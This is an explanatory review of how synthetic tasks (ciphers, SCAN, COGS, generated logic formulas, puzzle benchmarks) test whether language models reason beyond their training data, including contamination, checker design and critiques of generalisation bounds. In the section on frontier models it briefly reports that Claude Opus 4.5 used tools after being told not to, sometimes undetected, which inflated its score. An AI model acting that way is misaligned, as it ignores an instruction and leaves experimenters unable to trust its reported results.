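# Testing whether language models' reasoning holds up on unfamiliar synthetic tasks

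## What these tests ask, and why the tasks are artificial

Language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, learn to continue text by training on very large amounts of it. They can now answer many questions in mathematics, programming and logic that a person would answer by reasoning. Their training text also contains a huge number of such questions with worked answers, so a model that answers correctly may have carried out the steps, or it may have adapted the solution to a similar problem.

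Researchers who want to tell these apart often use synthetic tasks, in which a program generates the items, so the experimenter knows the exact structure, difficulty and correct answer of each one. Typical examples are letter ciphers, block puzzles and invented grammars. These tasks are useful because the experimenter can decide what will be new to the model, though hardly anyone cares for its own sake whether a model can do them.

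### A worked example

The experiments in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) are based on two operations on a string of letters. The letter shift replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The rotation moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Applying two operations in a row, with repeats allowed, gives four possible instructions. An experimenter might train a model on three of them and test it on the fourth.

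| Instruction | After step one | Answer | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift letters, then shift letters | NCCYR | APPLE | training |
| Shift letters, then rotate | NCCYR | CCYRN | training |
| Rotate, then shift letters | PPLEA | CCYRN | training |
| Rotate, then rotate | PPLEA | PLEAP | test only |

The training distribution is the source of the training examples, here five-letter strings under the first three instructions. New test items from that source are in distribution, while items from the bottom row are out of distribution (OOD). The deliberate difference between training and test is called a distribution shift. This shift tests compositional generalisation, which is success on new combinations of operations that each appeared in training. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, formally require that every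 part in the test (P_test ⊆ P_train) and every rule for combining parts (R_test ⊆ R_train) occur in training, and that no combination occur in both (C_train ∩ C_test = ∅).

A model may write PPLEA before it writes PLEAP. This intermediate text is its chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, usually by reinforcement learning (reward for good outputs), to write a long chain of thought before answering. In a synthetic task, the experimenter can check the steps as well as the answer, which is useful because a model can reach the right answer through a wrong step. Suppose training covered only "shift letters, then rotate", and the test asked for "rotate, then shift letters". Both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN. A model that ignores the new order and repeats the old procedure will write the wrong step, NCCYR, and then the right answer. Zhao and colleagues saw their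 models do this. It is a shortcut, a way of getting the right answer without the computation the task was meant to require.

Contamination is a simpler problem. If the training text already contained the line "APPLE rotated twice is PLEAP", or something close to it, the model could recall the answer. The usual score in this field, exact match, counts an output as correct only if every symbol is correct, so PLEPA scores the same as gibberish.

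A task is out of distribution only with respect to some stated property. The task in the bottom row of the table combines operations in a new way, but its alphabet, word length and number of steps are all familiar from training. Asking the same model to shift the letters of BANANA and then rotate the word would test length generalisation, because the instruction is familiar but the word is one letter longer than any in training. A report that a model failed out of distribution is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which property changed, and experimenters have sometimes been wrong about that.

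### Why ordinary benchmarks leave the question open

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and many benchmarks come from programming contests, school mathematics or professional exams. One reason to use artificial tasks instead is that these questions leak into models' training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, could measure the leak because they studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They searched a 1% sample of the initial training text and all of the later training sets for "semantic duplicates", items that pose a test problem in different words, or a more general problem whose solution covers it. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of contest programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Developers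 filter test questions out of their data, but the filters mostly look for matching strings of characters. No single method the researchers tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

The duplicates also raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues planted artificial duplicates of some items from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, in training data at the rate they estimated for real corpora (4 items in 10,000). Accuracy on the benchmark's other items rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. Contamination can therefore raise a model's score on questions it has never seen, even in paraphrase.

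Artificial puzzles can also end up in training data. The same search found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, word for word in one of Olmo's training sets, an error Olmo's developers have since fixed. Synthetic tasks are protected when a program generates new items for each test, but a fixed set of puzzles posted online loses that protection.

Even if a question never leaked into the training data, a model's result on it would be hard to interpret. Harder contest problems tend to be longer, need rarer facts and take more steps, so when a model fails one, nobody can tell which of these caused the failure. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, add that most natural problems have no definite number of steps. They can be broken up in many ways, some of which include subproblems the model has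 memorised. Working out how much reasoning was left would require knowing the training data, and for most of the models people use, only the developer knows it.

### Two designs

One response is to train the model oneself. A model trained from scratch has seen only data that the experimenters generated, so they can check whether it has met a given combination before. They can also change a single ingredient of the training data, train again, and see what difference it made. The drawback is that these models tend to be smaller and their training data narrower. Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on letter strings, with sizes ranging from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Such a model has had no chance to learn from prose, arithmetic or computer code what it means to do something twice. If it fails at "rotate, then rotate", the failure may reflect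 a limitation of language models in general or only of models that have read nothing but letter strings. This is a question of external validity, which is whether a result holds for models, tasks and conditions other than those tested.

The other response is to test deployed models, since the systems released for general use are the ones people care about. Their training data is very large and mostly undisclosed, so the experimenter can argue that an item is new but can't check. Koplow and colleagues make this argument about as well as one can. They generate large random logical formulas over zeros and ones, and point out that any particular formula is exceedingly unlikely to appear in training data. I find no fault with this argument, but it covers only the formula as a whole. As they acknowledge, the operations inside it have to be familiar, or the model could not do the task at all.

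Testing a deployed model also means testing its harness, the software around it that sets its prompts, memory, tools and number of attempts. The models' accuracy on these same formulas collapsed as the number of steps grew, but not when they could write and run code.

Some experiments fall in between. Researchers take a model that someone else has trained on general text and train it further on generated data. They know the data used in this last stage of training but have to guess what was used earlier.

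### SCAN

These tests build on an argument that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made in 1988. They wrote that anyone who understands *John loves Mary* can also understand *Mary loves John*, since the same parts and rules produce both, and they doubted that neural networks could capture this. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) turned the argument into a test for the neural networks of the time. Its dataset, SCAN, has 20,910 commands, which a small grammar builds from 13 words. Each command has one correct sequence of actions. "Jump thrice" gives JUMP JUMP JUMP, "jump opposite left" gives LTURN LTURN JUMP, and "jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, four times.

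They trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, from scratch in 180 configurations. They varied the split, which is how the commands are divided between training and test.

| Split | Training | Test | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of commands | the other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | commands needing up to 22 actions | commands needing 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "turn left" only on its own, other commands in full | combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
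| "Jump" | "jump" only on its own, other commands in full | combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

The last two rows look like the same test, but their scores are very different. Lake and Baroni trace this to the outputs. The action LTURN appears throughout the training data, because "walk left" already produces LTURN WALK, so the network has seen how it behaves inside a sequence. JUMP appears only as the answer to "jump". Adding 8 different combinations with "jump" to the training data raised the score to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. The networks could generalise, but they needed many examples where a person who had grasped the rule would need none. Their mistakes were also odd. For example, one network that did well on "turn left" could execute "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

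The length split tested more than length. "Walk around left thrice" takes 24 actions, so a ceiling of 22 removes that pattern from training entirely, and *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) puts the pattern's share of the test set at about 80%. The networks therefore faced an unfamiliar phrase and an unfamiliar length together, and the effects of the two can't be separated in their 20.8% score. The command is also short when counted in words, so a length test needs to state whether it counts words or actions. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) went further, arguing that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation at all.

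By 2020 some systems scored 100%. *Compositional Generalization by Learning Analytical Expressions* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2020) did it with a neural network that has a memory and works with symbolic functions. *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines* (2020) did it with a network that operates a small symbolic machine and sorts words that behave alike, such as "twice" and "thrice", into categories. Without the sorting, three of five runs dropped to around 20% on the length split. A network can read "jump around right thrice" as "right thrice" inside "around", which gives 16 actions instead of 24, and still score 100% in training because the pattern never occurs there. A person would reject that reading because "thrice" obviously works like "twice", but the designers had to build that preference into the system.

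*Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025) makes the usual complaint that the near-perfect methods need either extra generated data or drastic architecture changes that nobody has shown to scale beyond such benchmarks.

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) tested a large pretrained model, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, on SCAN without training it on the task themselves. With 14 worked translations in its prompt and ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model scored 16.2% on the length split. It scored 99.7% when they added eight examples of how to break a long command into short ones and had it solve the pieces in order, each with the earlier answers in view. The low first score makes it unlikely that the model was simply reciting SCAN from memory.

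Still, Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 translations to cover the meaning of every SCAN command, and the grammar has only 20 rules, as *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) points out. The prompt more or less gives the model the rules and the order in which to apply them, so the model only has to follow them reliably. That ability is worth something, but Lake and Baroni had asked whether a network would find the rules by itself.

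The newer models seem to do less well on that question. Fu and Liu fine-tuned two pretrained models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on SCAN's examples. They scored between 12% and 23% on the length split, depending on the model and the training method. Whether the split counts as solved depends on what help the models are allowed.

### COGS and after

SCAN covers very little of English. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) moved closer to real language with sentences that a model must translate into logical formulas, so that "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x1) AND smile.agent(x2, x1). The 24,155 training examples leave 21 deliberate gaps. For instance, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training, but as an object in test sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". Networks trained from scratch scored 96 to 99% on new sentences similar to the training examples, but averaged 16 to 35% across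 the gaps. Scores could vary widely between networks that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their examples, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points.

That average combines two very different results. The network sometimes succeeded at putting a known word into a known structure, as with the hedgehog, but it almost never handled new structures. Clauses or phrases were nested at most two deep in the training sentences and three to twelve deep in the test sentences. Accuracy was near zero even at depths of three to five, which people can follow. In 90.3% of the nesting errors, the network stopped writing too early. Showing each held-out word in 100 training examples instead of one improved results on the words but could not help with the structures.

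Some of the difficulty of COGS lay in its notation. *ReCOGS* (2023) identified three details of how COGS writes its formulas that strongly affect scores but have nothing to do with whether a model has understood the sentence.

Pretrained models do much better on COGS; Fu and Liu's reached 81 to 84%. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that even pretraining on languages other than English, or on computer code, improved generalisation. But pretraining on internet text exposes a model to many sentences with words like "hedgehog" as grammatical objects, which largely fills the gap left in the COGS training set. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) tested this by replacing words in compositional tests with ones that had not occurred in pretraining. The pretrained models' scores fell drastically, while those of models without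 pretraining did not.

A test written for models trained from scratch no longer measured the same thing. Current work on reasoning models tries to avoid this by generating new problems instead of hiding words. Koplow and colleagues, for example, draw their formulas at random and ask the model for the next term, one at a time, at whatever depth they choose. They designed the task so that a model cannot find the term from the new data alone, the earlier terms alone, or an imbalance between zeros and ones.

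## How a controlled task is built

A synthetic task has a generator, which produces the items, and a checker, which marks the answers. It usually also has a difficulty setting, a rule that separates training items from test items, and controls against shortcuts. A mistake in any of these parts changes what a score means, often without making the score look odd.

### The generator

A generator is a program that takes a few settings and a random seed and returns a problem with its answer. The seed is a number that fixes all the program's random choices. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides a library of more than 100 generators for tasks ranging from algebra to games. Some settings change a problem's difficulty, such as the number of nodes in a graph. Others change its structure, such as the depth of a proof, or only its appearance, such as the names of the variables.

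Stojanovski and colleagues write that the library removes worries about memorisation because no two generated items are identical. This can't be true of every task. One task is to spell words backwards, and in one experiment they start a model on three-letter words. The alphabet allows only 17,576 of these.

A task with a very large number of possible items may still require a model to know only a few different answers. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) wrote generators for 44 tasks in *BEYONDBENCH*. In one of them, N-Queens, the model has to place queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. They count more than 10^12 different items for this task, but the boards are only 4 to 12 squares wide, and any valid arrangement is marked correct. Unless an item comes with extra conditions, such as a queen already on the board, a model could answer it from nine memorised arrangements,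 one for each board size.

### The checker

For sorting or arithmetic, the checker computes the answer. For puzzles with several correct answers, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attack each other, a checker that compares the output with one stored solution will mark other correct answers wrong. Srivastava and colleagues therefore run a constraint solver, a program that searches systematically through the possible solutions, to confirm that an item has exactly one solution or to list all of them. They also leave out items whose shortest answer would exceed the model's output limit, because an answer cut off by the limit is not evidence of how well the model reasons.

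The checker also has to find the answer in the model's output. Koplow and colleagues noticed that models often didn't use the required notation, so they wrote a parser that accepts correct answers in other formats. With a stricter parser, part of the error rate would have measured failures to follow formatting rules.

A checker can also be too lenient, which designers can test by giving it wrong answers. *ChiProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents experiment on a digital circuit through its pins and then build a replacement, includes deliberately broken circuits that its tests had to reject. Sixteen of the agents' submissions scored above 99% without passing every test case. Those circuits are faulty, but a checker that tried fewer cases might have accepted some of them.

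Checking each step is harder than checking the answer, because a problem can usually be solved in many ways. A model may take a step that appears in no stored solution but still leads toward the right answer.

### The difficulty setting

Experimenters raise the difficulty to see where a model starts to fail. When Stojanovski and colleagues switched from easy to hard settings, the accuracy of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two early reasoning models, fell by 72 and 62 percentage points on tasks about computer code, and by 34 and 30 points on tasks about graphs. They suggest that the models may have learned to apply solution templates without learning to reason robustly.

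A fall like this is weak evidence for templates. A solver that understands a task perfectly and gets each step right 99% of the time will complete ten steps without error in 90% of cases, but a hundred steps in only 37%. Distinguishing templates from accumulated slips requires looking at the errors or changing only the number of steps. Many difficulty settings change other things too. Srivastava and colleagues report that models solve 80 to 90% of Sudoku puzzles on a 4×4 grid and under 10% on a 9×9 grid, but the larger grid also has more symbols, more rules to satisfy and five times as many cells to write down.

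A setting meant to make a task harder can make it easier. In cryptarithmetic, each letter in a sum stands for a digit, and the solver has to find out which. The accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words grew longer, though one would expect longer words to be harder. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that the richer structure of larger constraint puzzles helps. Longer words do give more columns that have to add up, and each column rules out some wrong digits. The result is a counterexample to their statement elsewhere that difficulty rises steadily with the benchmark's parameters. Measuring how much work a simple solver did on each puzzle might have revealed the reversal before any models were tested.

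### Dividing training from test

In SCAN, the split meant to test length also removed a whole pattern from training. Generators make such accidents easier to avoid because the experimenter can set each property separately, but the experimenter still has to choose which property to hold back. Changing only the seed is easiest, but it gives an in-distribution test no matter how many items the generator can produce. Holding back large sizes, certain combinations or whole kinds of task gives a harder test.

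In one experiment, Srivastava and colleagues generated the training items with random seed 123 and the test items with seed 42, which they say ensures zero overlap. Using different seeds makes overlap unlikely when there are very many possible items, but two seeds can easily produce the same puzzle for the smallest boards and grids.

A fixed seed also makes it possible to train on the exact test. All of the main results use seed 42 so that every model faces identical items, and because the code is public, anyone can regenerate those items. Each new evaluation can easily use a new seed that isn't published beforehand, though scores from different evaluations are then slightly less comparable.

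### Blocking shortcuts

Designers most often skimp on the last part. A model may solve the task by a method other than the intended one, so showing that the intended method works isn't enough. Simple precautions include balancing the answers so that always guessing "yes" gives no advantage, and working out what a random guesser would score. A more demanding one is to write solvers that lack some of the information and confirm that they fail. Doing this for 100 tasks would be a lot of work. Koplow and colleagues did it for one, the logical formulas mentioned earlier. They published the work in February 2026 as *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"* and changed the title when they revised it in September.

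Their generator builds each formula out of terms, and each term has one switch bit and a few payload bits. A term equals 1 if its switch and all its payload bits are 1, and otherwise it equals 0. The output of the whole formula is the XOR ("exclusive or") of the terms, which is 1 if an odd number of them equal 1:

f = t₁ ⊕ t₂ ⊕ … ⊕ tₙ, with tⱼ = aⱼ · Mⱼ(v)

Here aⱼ is the switch for term j, v is the row of payload bits, and Mⱼ(v) is the product of the payload bits that belong to term j. The generator picks at random which bits belong to each term, independently of the other terms.

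The model has to recover the formula one term at a time. At depth g, it receives the first g terms, called the prefix, and a batch of new data, and it must say which payload bits make up term g+1. Each row of data shows the bits and the formula's output, called the label. The switch of the next term is always on and those of later terms are always off, while the switches of the earlier terms are on or off at random. The label is therefore the XOR of two things, the combined value of the earlier terms and the value of the term the model is looking for:

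y = (a₁M₁(v) ⊕ … ⊕ a_g M_g(v)) ⊕ M_{g+1}(v)

The part in brackets is the mask. It hides the value of the next term, but anyone who knows the prefix can calculate the mask and remove it.

### A three-term example

Suppose there are four payload bits, A to D, and each term uses one of the six possible pairs. The first term is "A and B", the second is "B and C", and the third is unknown. Each row has three ones and one zero, so both bits in any pair are ones in half of the possible rows.

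| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | A B C D | Label | Mask | Label without mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 1 1 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| off | on | 1 0 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| on | on | 0 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| on | on | 1 1 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The solver sees the first four columns and works out the mask from the two known terms. In the first row, for example, only switch 1 is on, and A and B are both 1, so the mask is 1. Removing the mask changes the label from 0 to 1. Repeating this for every row shows that the third term must be 1 in the first two rows. The only bits on in both rows are A and D, so the answer is "A and D", which also fits the last two rows.

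A solver that took the labels at face value would find that "C and D" fits all four rows, but that answer is wrong. C and D are both on in the second and third rows, where the label is 1, and not both on in the other two, where it is 0. A solver that knew there was a mask but not which terms produced it would have to guess, because each of the six pairs fits these four rows for some choice of the first two terms. A solver with only the history would also have to guess, because the generator drew the third term independently of the first two.

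### What the proofs cover

Koplow and colleagues define four classes of solver, which may see the prefix and the data, only the data, only the prefix, or parts of each. The first class should succeed, and the other three should do no better than chance. If there are p payload bits and each term uses d−1 of them, the chance rate is 1/C(p, d−1), where C(p, d−1) is the number of ways to choose the bits. In the tests of language models, p was 12 and d was 4, so the chance rate was 1 in 220, or about 0.45%.

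For solvers that see only the prefix, the proof is complete, because independent draws carry no information about each other. For solvers that see only the data, the proof depends on terms being balanced between 0 and 1. If each term equaled 1 in exactly half of cases, a single earlier term with its switch on would completely hide the next one. With 12 payload bits, the closest the designers can get is ten ones in each row, which makes a term equal 1 in 120 of 220 cases, or about 55%. The small remaining bias shrinks by a factor of 11 with each additional switch that is on.

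Koplow and colleagues present this guarantee as holding for one row at a time. It does not cover a whole batch, where all 32 rows depend on the same hidden terms and a solver might learn more by combining rows. At depth 1, the only earlier switch is off in about half of the rows, and those rows show the next term directly, so shallow items are a weaker test of using the history. At depth 31, a given row has no mask only about once in two billion cases. Combining rows won't help much there either, since 32 labels carry at most 32 bits of information and specifying the 31 earlier terms takes about 240 bits. The deep items are therefore much better protected than the proof alone establishes.

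They also ran all four kinds of solver on 2,000 generated formulas at each depth. The solver with full information stayed accurate at every depth, and the prefix-only solver remained at chance. The accuracy of the other two often collapsed as depth increased.

The task is also provably solvable, so a model's near-zero score can't be explained by the puzzle being impossible. As in the example, the method is to remove the mask, keep the rows where the remaining label is 1, and find the payload bits that are on in all of them. With the settings used for language models, this should leave about 17 of the 32 rows, and the method is then proven to give the right answer at least 87% of the time. The rows labeled 0 help to settle the remaining cases.

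### How the models did

The score is the step-success probability, γ_g, the chance that the model names term g+1 correctly when given the first g terms. It comes from the Diligent Learner, a theory by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua in which a model solves long problems by proposing steps and backtracking from bad ones. The search remains feasible as long as γ does not shrink towards zero as the solution gets longer. Koplow and colleagues treat their figures as upper bounds because the benchmark always supplies a correct prefix, so the model never has to continue from its own earlier mistakes.

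The experiment used four versions of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba: an ordinary and a "thinking" (reasoning) version at each of two sizes, 4 and 30 billion parameters. The 3,000 test formulas were split evenly between depths 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31. Without code, the ordinary 4-billion model's results were indistinguishable from guessing even at depth 1. The larger thinking model did clearly better than the ordinary model of the same size at lower depths, but its performance dropped sharply at around depth 15 and then approached chance.

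A single step can involve a lot of work. At depth 31, about half of the earlier switches are on in each of the 32 rows, so the model has to evaluate roughly 500 small terms before it can start looking for the next one. At depth 127, it has to evaluate about 2,000. Omitting one earlier term corrupts about 27% of the unmasked labels, and omitting two corrupts about 40%, which is close to the 50% error rate of random guessing.

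Koplow and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the history the models used by working out how many earlier terms a partial solver would need to get the same score. The February version gives 77% for the larger thinking model in the text but 47% in a table. In the revision, they measure how many more terms a model seems to use for each term added to the prefix. Without code, the figure ranges from 0.71 to 1.04, but they warn that the top value, from the small thinking model, is misleading because that model's accuracy collapses from depth 15 onwards. The comparison cannot show whether a model ignored some terms or miscalculated them.

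In the February version they also tested three leading models of the time, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, at depths 31, 63 and 127. These models did far better than the small ones at depth 31. They got substantially worse as depth increased when told not to use tools, but stayed close to 100% even at depth 127 when allowed to write and run code.

These results rest on only 60 questions per model, because the long answers were expensive. That is about ten for each depth and condition if the questions were spread evenly. A model with 75% accuracy would still answer all ten correctly about 6% of the time. Opus also often used tools after being told not to, and the experimenters could not always detect it, so its reported score without code is too high by an unknown amount.

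The revision also lets the small models run code, and the pattern is clearer there. With code, each term added to the prefix raised the number of terms they seemed to use by 0.96 to 1.08, so their error rate no longer depended on depth. The small thinking model often needed several rounds of running a program and repairing it based on the result, and it improved when allowed more rounds. In a control condition, models had the history but could not run any more code, and their accuracy was between 0 and 0.4%, no better than guessing. The gain evidently depends on running the code. Longer answers do not explain it, since total token use (tokens are the chunks of text a model reads and writes) stayed within about 35% of the level without tools.

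### Does success with code count?

Koplow and colleagues split each step into working out what the inputs imply and carrying out the calculation. Code does the calculation. If the goal is to learn what a system can do, a success with code should count, just as we would say an engineer can solve a problem if she solves it with a computer.

The benchmark is weaker evidence of long reasoning, though, because the prompt already gives the form of the formula, the known terms, the switch that matters and the bits to search. A short program can then remove the mask and try all 220 candidates, and it works at depth 3 and at depth 127. Any model that can write this program will score nearly the same at every depth. When a loop carries out the steps, the depth setting, which was the point of the benchmark, no longer measures the model.

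The result mainly helps explain why the models fail without code. A model that writes a correct program has understood the problem, so when it fails in plain text, it most likely made a mistake somewhere in hundreds of small calculations. This suggests that the models had some grasp of the unfamiliar formula, and it confirms that their written reasoning is unreliable over long calculations. The evidence of understanding is weaker for the small models, because some of them reached a working program only by trial and error.

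Using code improves a model's scores but does not let it solve every task. Srivastava and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on their hardest problems with and without code, and its average score rose from 50.3% to 67.2% with code. On 9×9 Sudoku the score rose from 12.3% to 67.2%, which is still surprisingly low, since a standard search program solves any such puzzle. GPT-5 made successful tool calls 94.2% of the time, picked the right tool 89.1% of the time, wrote correct code 91.3% of the time and read the result correctly 88.7% of the time. If these failures were independent, about 68% of attempts would succeed at all four steps. That is close to the Sudoku score, although the rates are not specific to Sudoku.

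Tools can also change a ranking. On Srivastava and colleagues' leaderboard, GPT-5 scores 83.6% overall with tools, but it averaged 66.8% without them. GPT-OSS-120B, the best of the open models, scores 76.0%, so it was ahead of GPT-5 on equal terms. Srivastava and colleagues take the lead of the proprietary models as a sign of innovations beyond size, but GPT-5's lead over GPT-OSS-120B depends on tools.

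### New items, familiar puzzles

Fresh items protect against memorised answers. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that if a task has 10^15 possible items and the training data contain fewer than 10^12 of them, the chance that a new item is already in the training data is below one in a thousand. When they gave GPT-5 a search engine, its score on AIME24, a published set of competition problems, rose from 72.1% to 89.3%, presumably because the solutions are online. Its score on their own hard problems rose by only about 1.5 points.

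The calculation counts only identical items as matches. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that paraphrases and partial overlaps also matter, and that counting them changes the numbers. If two Sudoku grids count as the same puzzle when one is the other with its digits swapped, there are far fewer distinct puzzles. If puzzles count as the same whenever the same method solves them, all Sudoku grids are one puzzle. The search experiment can't help with this, because a model that already knows how to solve a type of puzzle doesn't need to look anything up.

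Their own training experiment shows how much familiarity is worth. They generated 66,000 items with one seed, trained five models on them, and tested the models on items from another seed. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 61.6% | 89.2% |
| Medium | 30.3% | 68.4% |
| Hard | 16.4% | 28.6% |
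| Overall | 36.1% | 57.4% |

Training on a fifth of the items raised the overall score from 36.1% to 48.7%. That was more than half of the total gain, as the full training set brought the score to 57.4%. Srivastava and colleagues regard the improvement as proof that the benchmark resists contamination, because the model could only improve by learning general methods. They have a point, since learning a method differs from learning an answer, and the hard problems remained hard. But both kinds of practice matter when testing how a model handles unfamiliar problems. Libraries such as Reasoning Gym exist largely to supply training data, so a deployed model may well have practised on the same type of puzzle that a tester later generates. Someone who saw only the scores of 36.1% and 57.4% might conclude that they came from two models, one much better at reasoning about new problems, and could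 not tell that the higher score came from the same model after practice.

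## Measuring how far a test lies from the training data

An experimenter who holds back a combination or a length from training knows that the test differs from the training data, but not by how much. Zhao and colleagues claim that chains of thought get less reliable as the test moves further from the training data. Checking this requires a measure of distance that does not depend on how well the model did.

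### Total variation distance

Zhao and colleagues use total variation distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Take any set of possible items, and compare how likely training is to produce an item from that set with how likely the test is to do so. The distance is the largest such difference over all sets:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all sets of items A

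The distance is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no items in common. Suppose training uses three of the four letter-string instructions equally often, and the test uses all four equally often. The largest difference is for "rotate, then rotate", which makes up a quarter of the test and none of the training data, so the distance is 1/4. If the test contains only "rotate, then rotate", the distance is 1.

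Their theorem concerns risk, which is the average loss (the penalty for errors). With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R_train + 2B · TV + B · √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

where R_train is the average loss on the n training examples and B is the largest possible loss. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs 0, so that B is 1, and a model makes no mistakes on 10,000 training examples. With δ at 0.05, the last term is about 0.012. At a distance of 1/4, the bound allows an error rate of up to 51%. At 1/2 it allows 101%, and at 1 it allows 201%, when no error rate can exceed 100%.

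The factor of 2 is unnecessary, because a loss between 0 and B can change by at most B times the distance. Even without it, the bound at distance 1 allows every answer to be wrong. The distance is 1 whenever the test items never occur in training, as in most tests of unfamiliar problems. "Rotate, then rotate" and an exam in tax law are both at distance 1 from the other three instructions, so this distance doesn't distinguish a similar task from an unrelated one.

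An upper bound can't predict failure, because a model that solved every held-out item would satisfy the bound just as well as one that solved none. Zhao and colleagues call the theorem a theoretical foundation for their view, but the evidence that models fail comes entirely from their experiments, where exact match on a held-out combination was 0.01%.

The last term has a separate problem. The proof, in an appendix, applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent values is likely to stray from its expected value. This works for a model fixed before anyone draws the examples, but training selects a model because it does well on those examples. A lookup table that had memorised all 10,000 would have a training loss of 0 and could still get every new item wrong, even with no distribution shift. The proof would need a further term for the range of models that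 training could have produced. The simplest fix is to measure the loss on fresh items from the training distribution instead, which the experimenters can easily generate.

### Scores for partial novelty

Because total variation can't rank tests that are all at distance 1, Zhao and colleagues also define separate scores for new tasks, lengths and formats. The task score adds up what is new in an item:

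score = α · (letters in new positions) + β · (new operations) + γ · (1 if the combination is new)

This separates the cases. A new combination of two known operations scores γ, one with a single unknown operation scores β + γ, and one with two unknown operations scores 2β + γ. But the weights have no set values, so the score can't be used to compare a new letter with a new operation.

They use this score to derive a theorem that success declines exponentially as novelty increases. The derivation assumes that each new element independently multiplies the chance of success by some factor below 1. A model that generalised perfectly would have a factor of exactly 1, which the assumption rules out. They also describe a threshold beyond which the decline sets in, but the proof places it at or below zero, so it doesn't mark a point where anything changes.

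The length score is circular because it is defined as an increasing function of the extra error at a given length, so errors increase with distance by definition. The curve behind it is an acknowledged modelling assumption. The format score avoids this problem. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, to measure how closely the test prompt resembles the most similar training prompt. An experimenter can compute it before running the model, but the result depends on the choice of embedding.

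### Bounding a task by its steps

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, ask how familiar each step is instead of how familiar the whole problem is. Suppose a model has practised single steps but has never met the multi-step task they make up. If the task takes T steps and each step consists of k tokens, then

R_task ≤ (B · k / log 2) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

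where R₁ to R_T are the risks on the individual steps.

The proof uses the fact that if the final answer is wrong, some step must have been the first to go wrong. Everything the model had written before that step was correct, so it made the mistake on a familiar kind of input. The chance of a wrong answer is therefore at most the sum of the chances of error at each step. With nine steps and a 1% chance of error at each, the chance of a wrong answer is at most 9%.

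The factor in front relates errors to loss. If a model ranks a wrong token as most likely, it has given the right token a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least log 2 on that token, or (log 2)/k when averaged over the step's k tokens. The factor does not grow with the number of steps, but the sum usually does. Liang and colleagues show that this growth is unavoidable in general by constructing a task in which any error makes the answer wrong. With ten tokens per step, the bound is informative only if the losses on all the steps add up to less than about 0.07.

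The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded, that the model always writes its most likely token, and that the model's input at each step contains everything needed for the next step. Most importantly, it assumes that the training steps, including the whole input to each, come from the same distribution as the steps on the correct path through the new task. The theory covers supervised training on visible steps but not reinforcement learning, so it does not directly apply to current reasoning models.

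In practice, a step's true risk can only be estimated from the average loss on n examples. Liang and colleagues account for the estimation error with a term that grows as √(T/n) for T steps. The term would grow as T/√n if each step had its own model, but here one model handles all the steps, so every example helps to fit it. For nine steps, the term is therefore three times as large as for one step, instead of nine times. This assumes n examples for each step. If the total number of examples is fixed instead, a longer task leaves fewer examples for each step, and the term grows in proportion to T. Sharing one model still reduces the error by the same factor, because the error for separate models would also grow faster.

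Unlike the sampling term in Zhao and colleagues' theorem, this one applies to a model chosen using the data, because it includes a measure of how well the whole class of models can fit noise. For a real network, however, the term also grows with the square root of the number of trainable parameters. Even light fine-tuning adjusts millions of parameters on a few thousand examples, so unless the unspecified constants are tiny, the bound will be far too loose to guarantee any particular accuracy. It is still useful for showing how errors can add up.

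If the practice steps come from a different distribution than the steps of the task, the bound gains one more term per step, equal to the largest difference in risk between the two distributions for any model in the class. This term is less strict than total variation because it is zero when the change in distribution affects no model's risk. But for a flexible class and a completely new kind of input, it can be as large as B, which makes the bound as uninformative as before.

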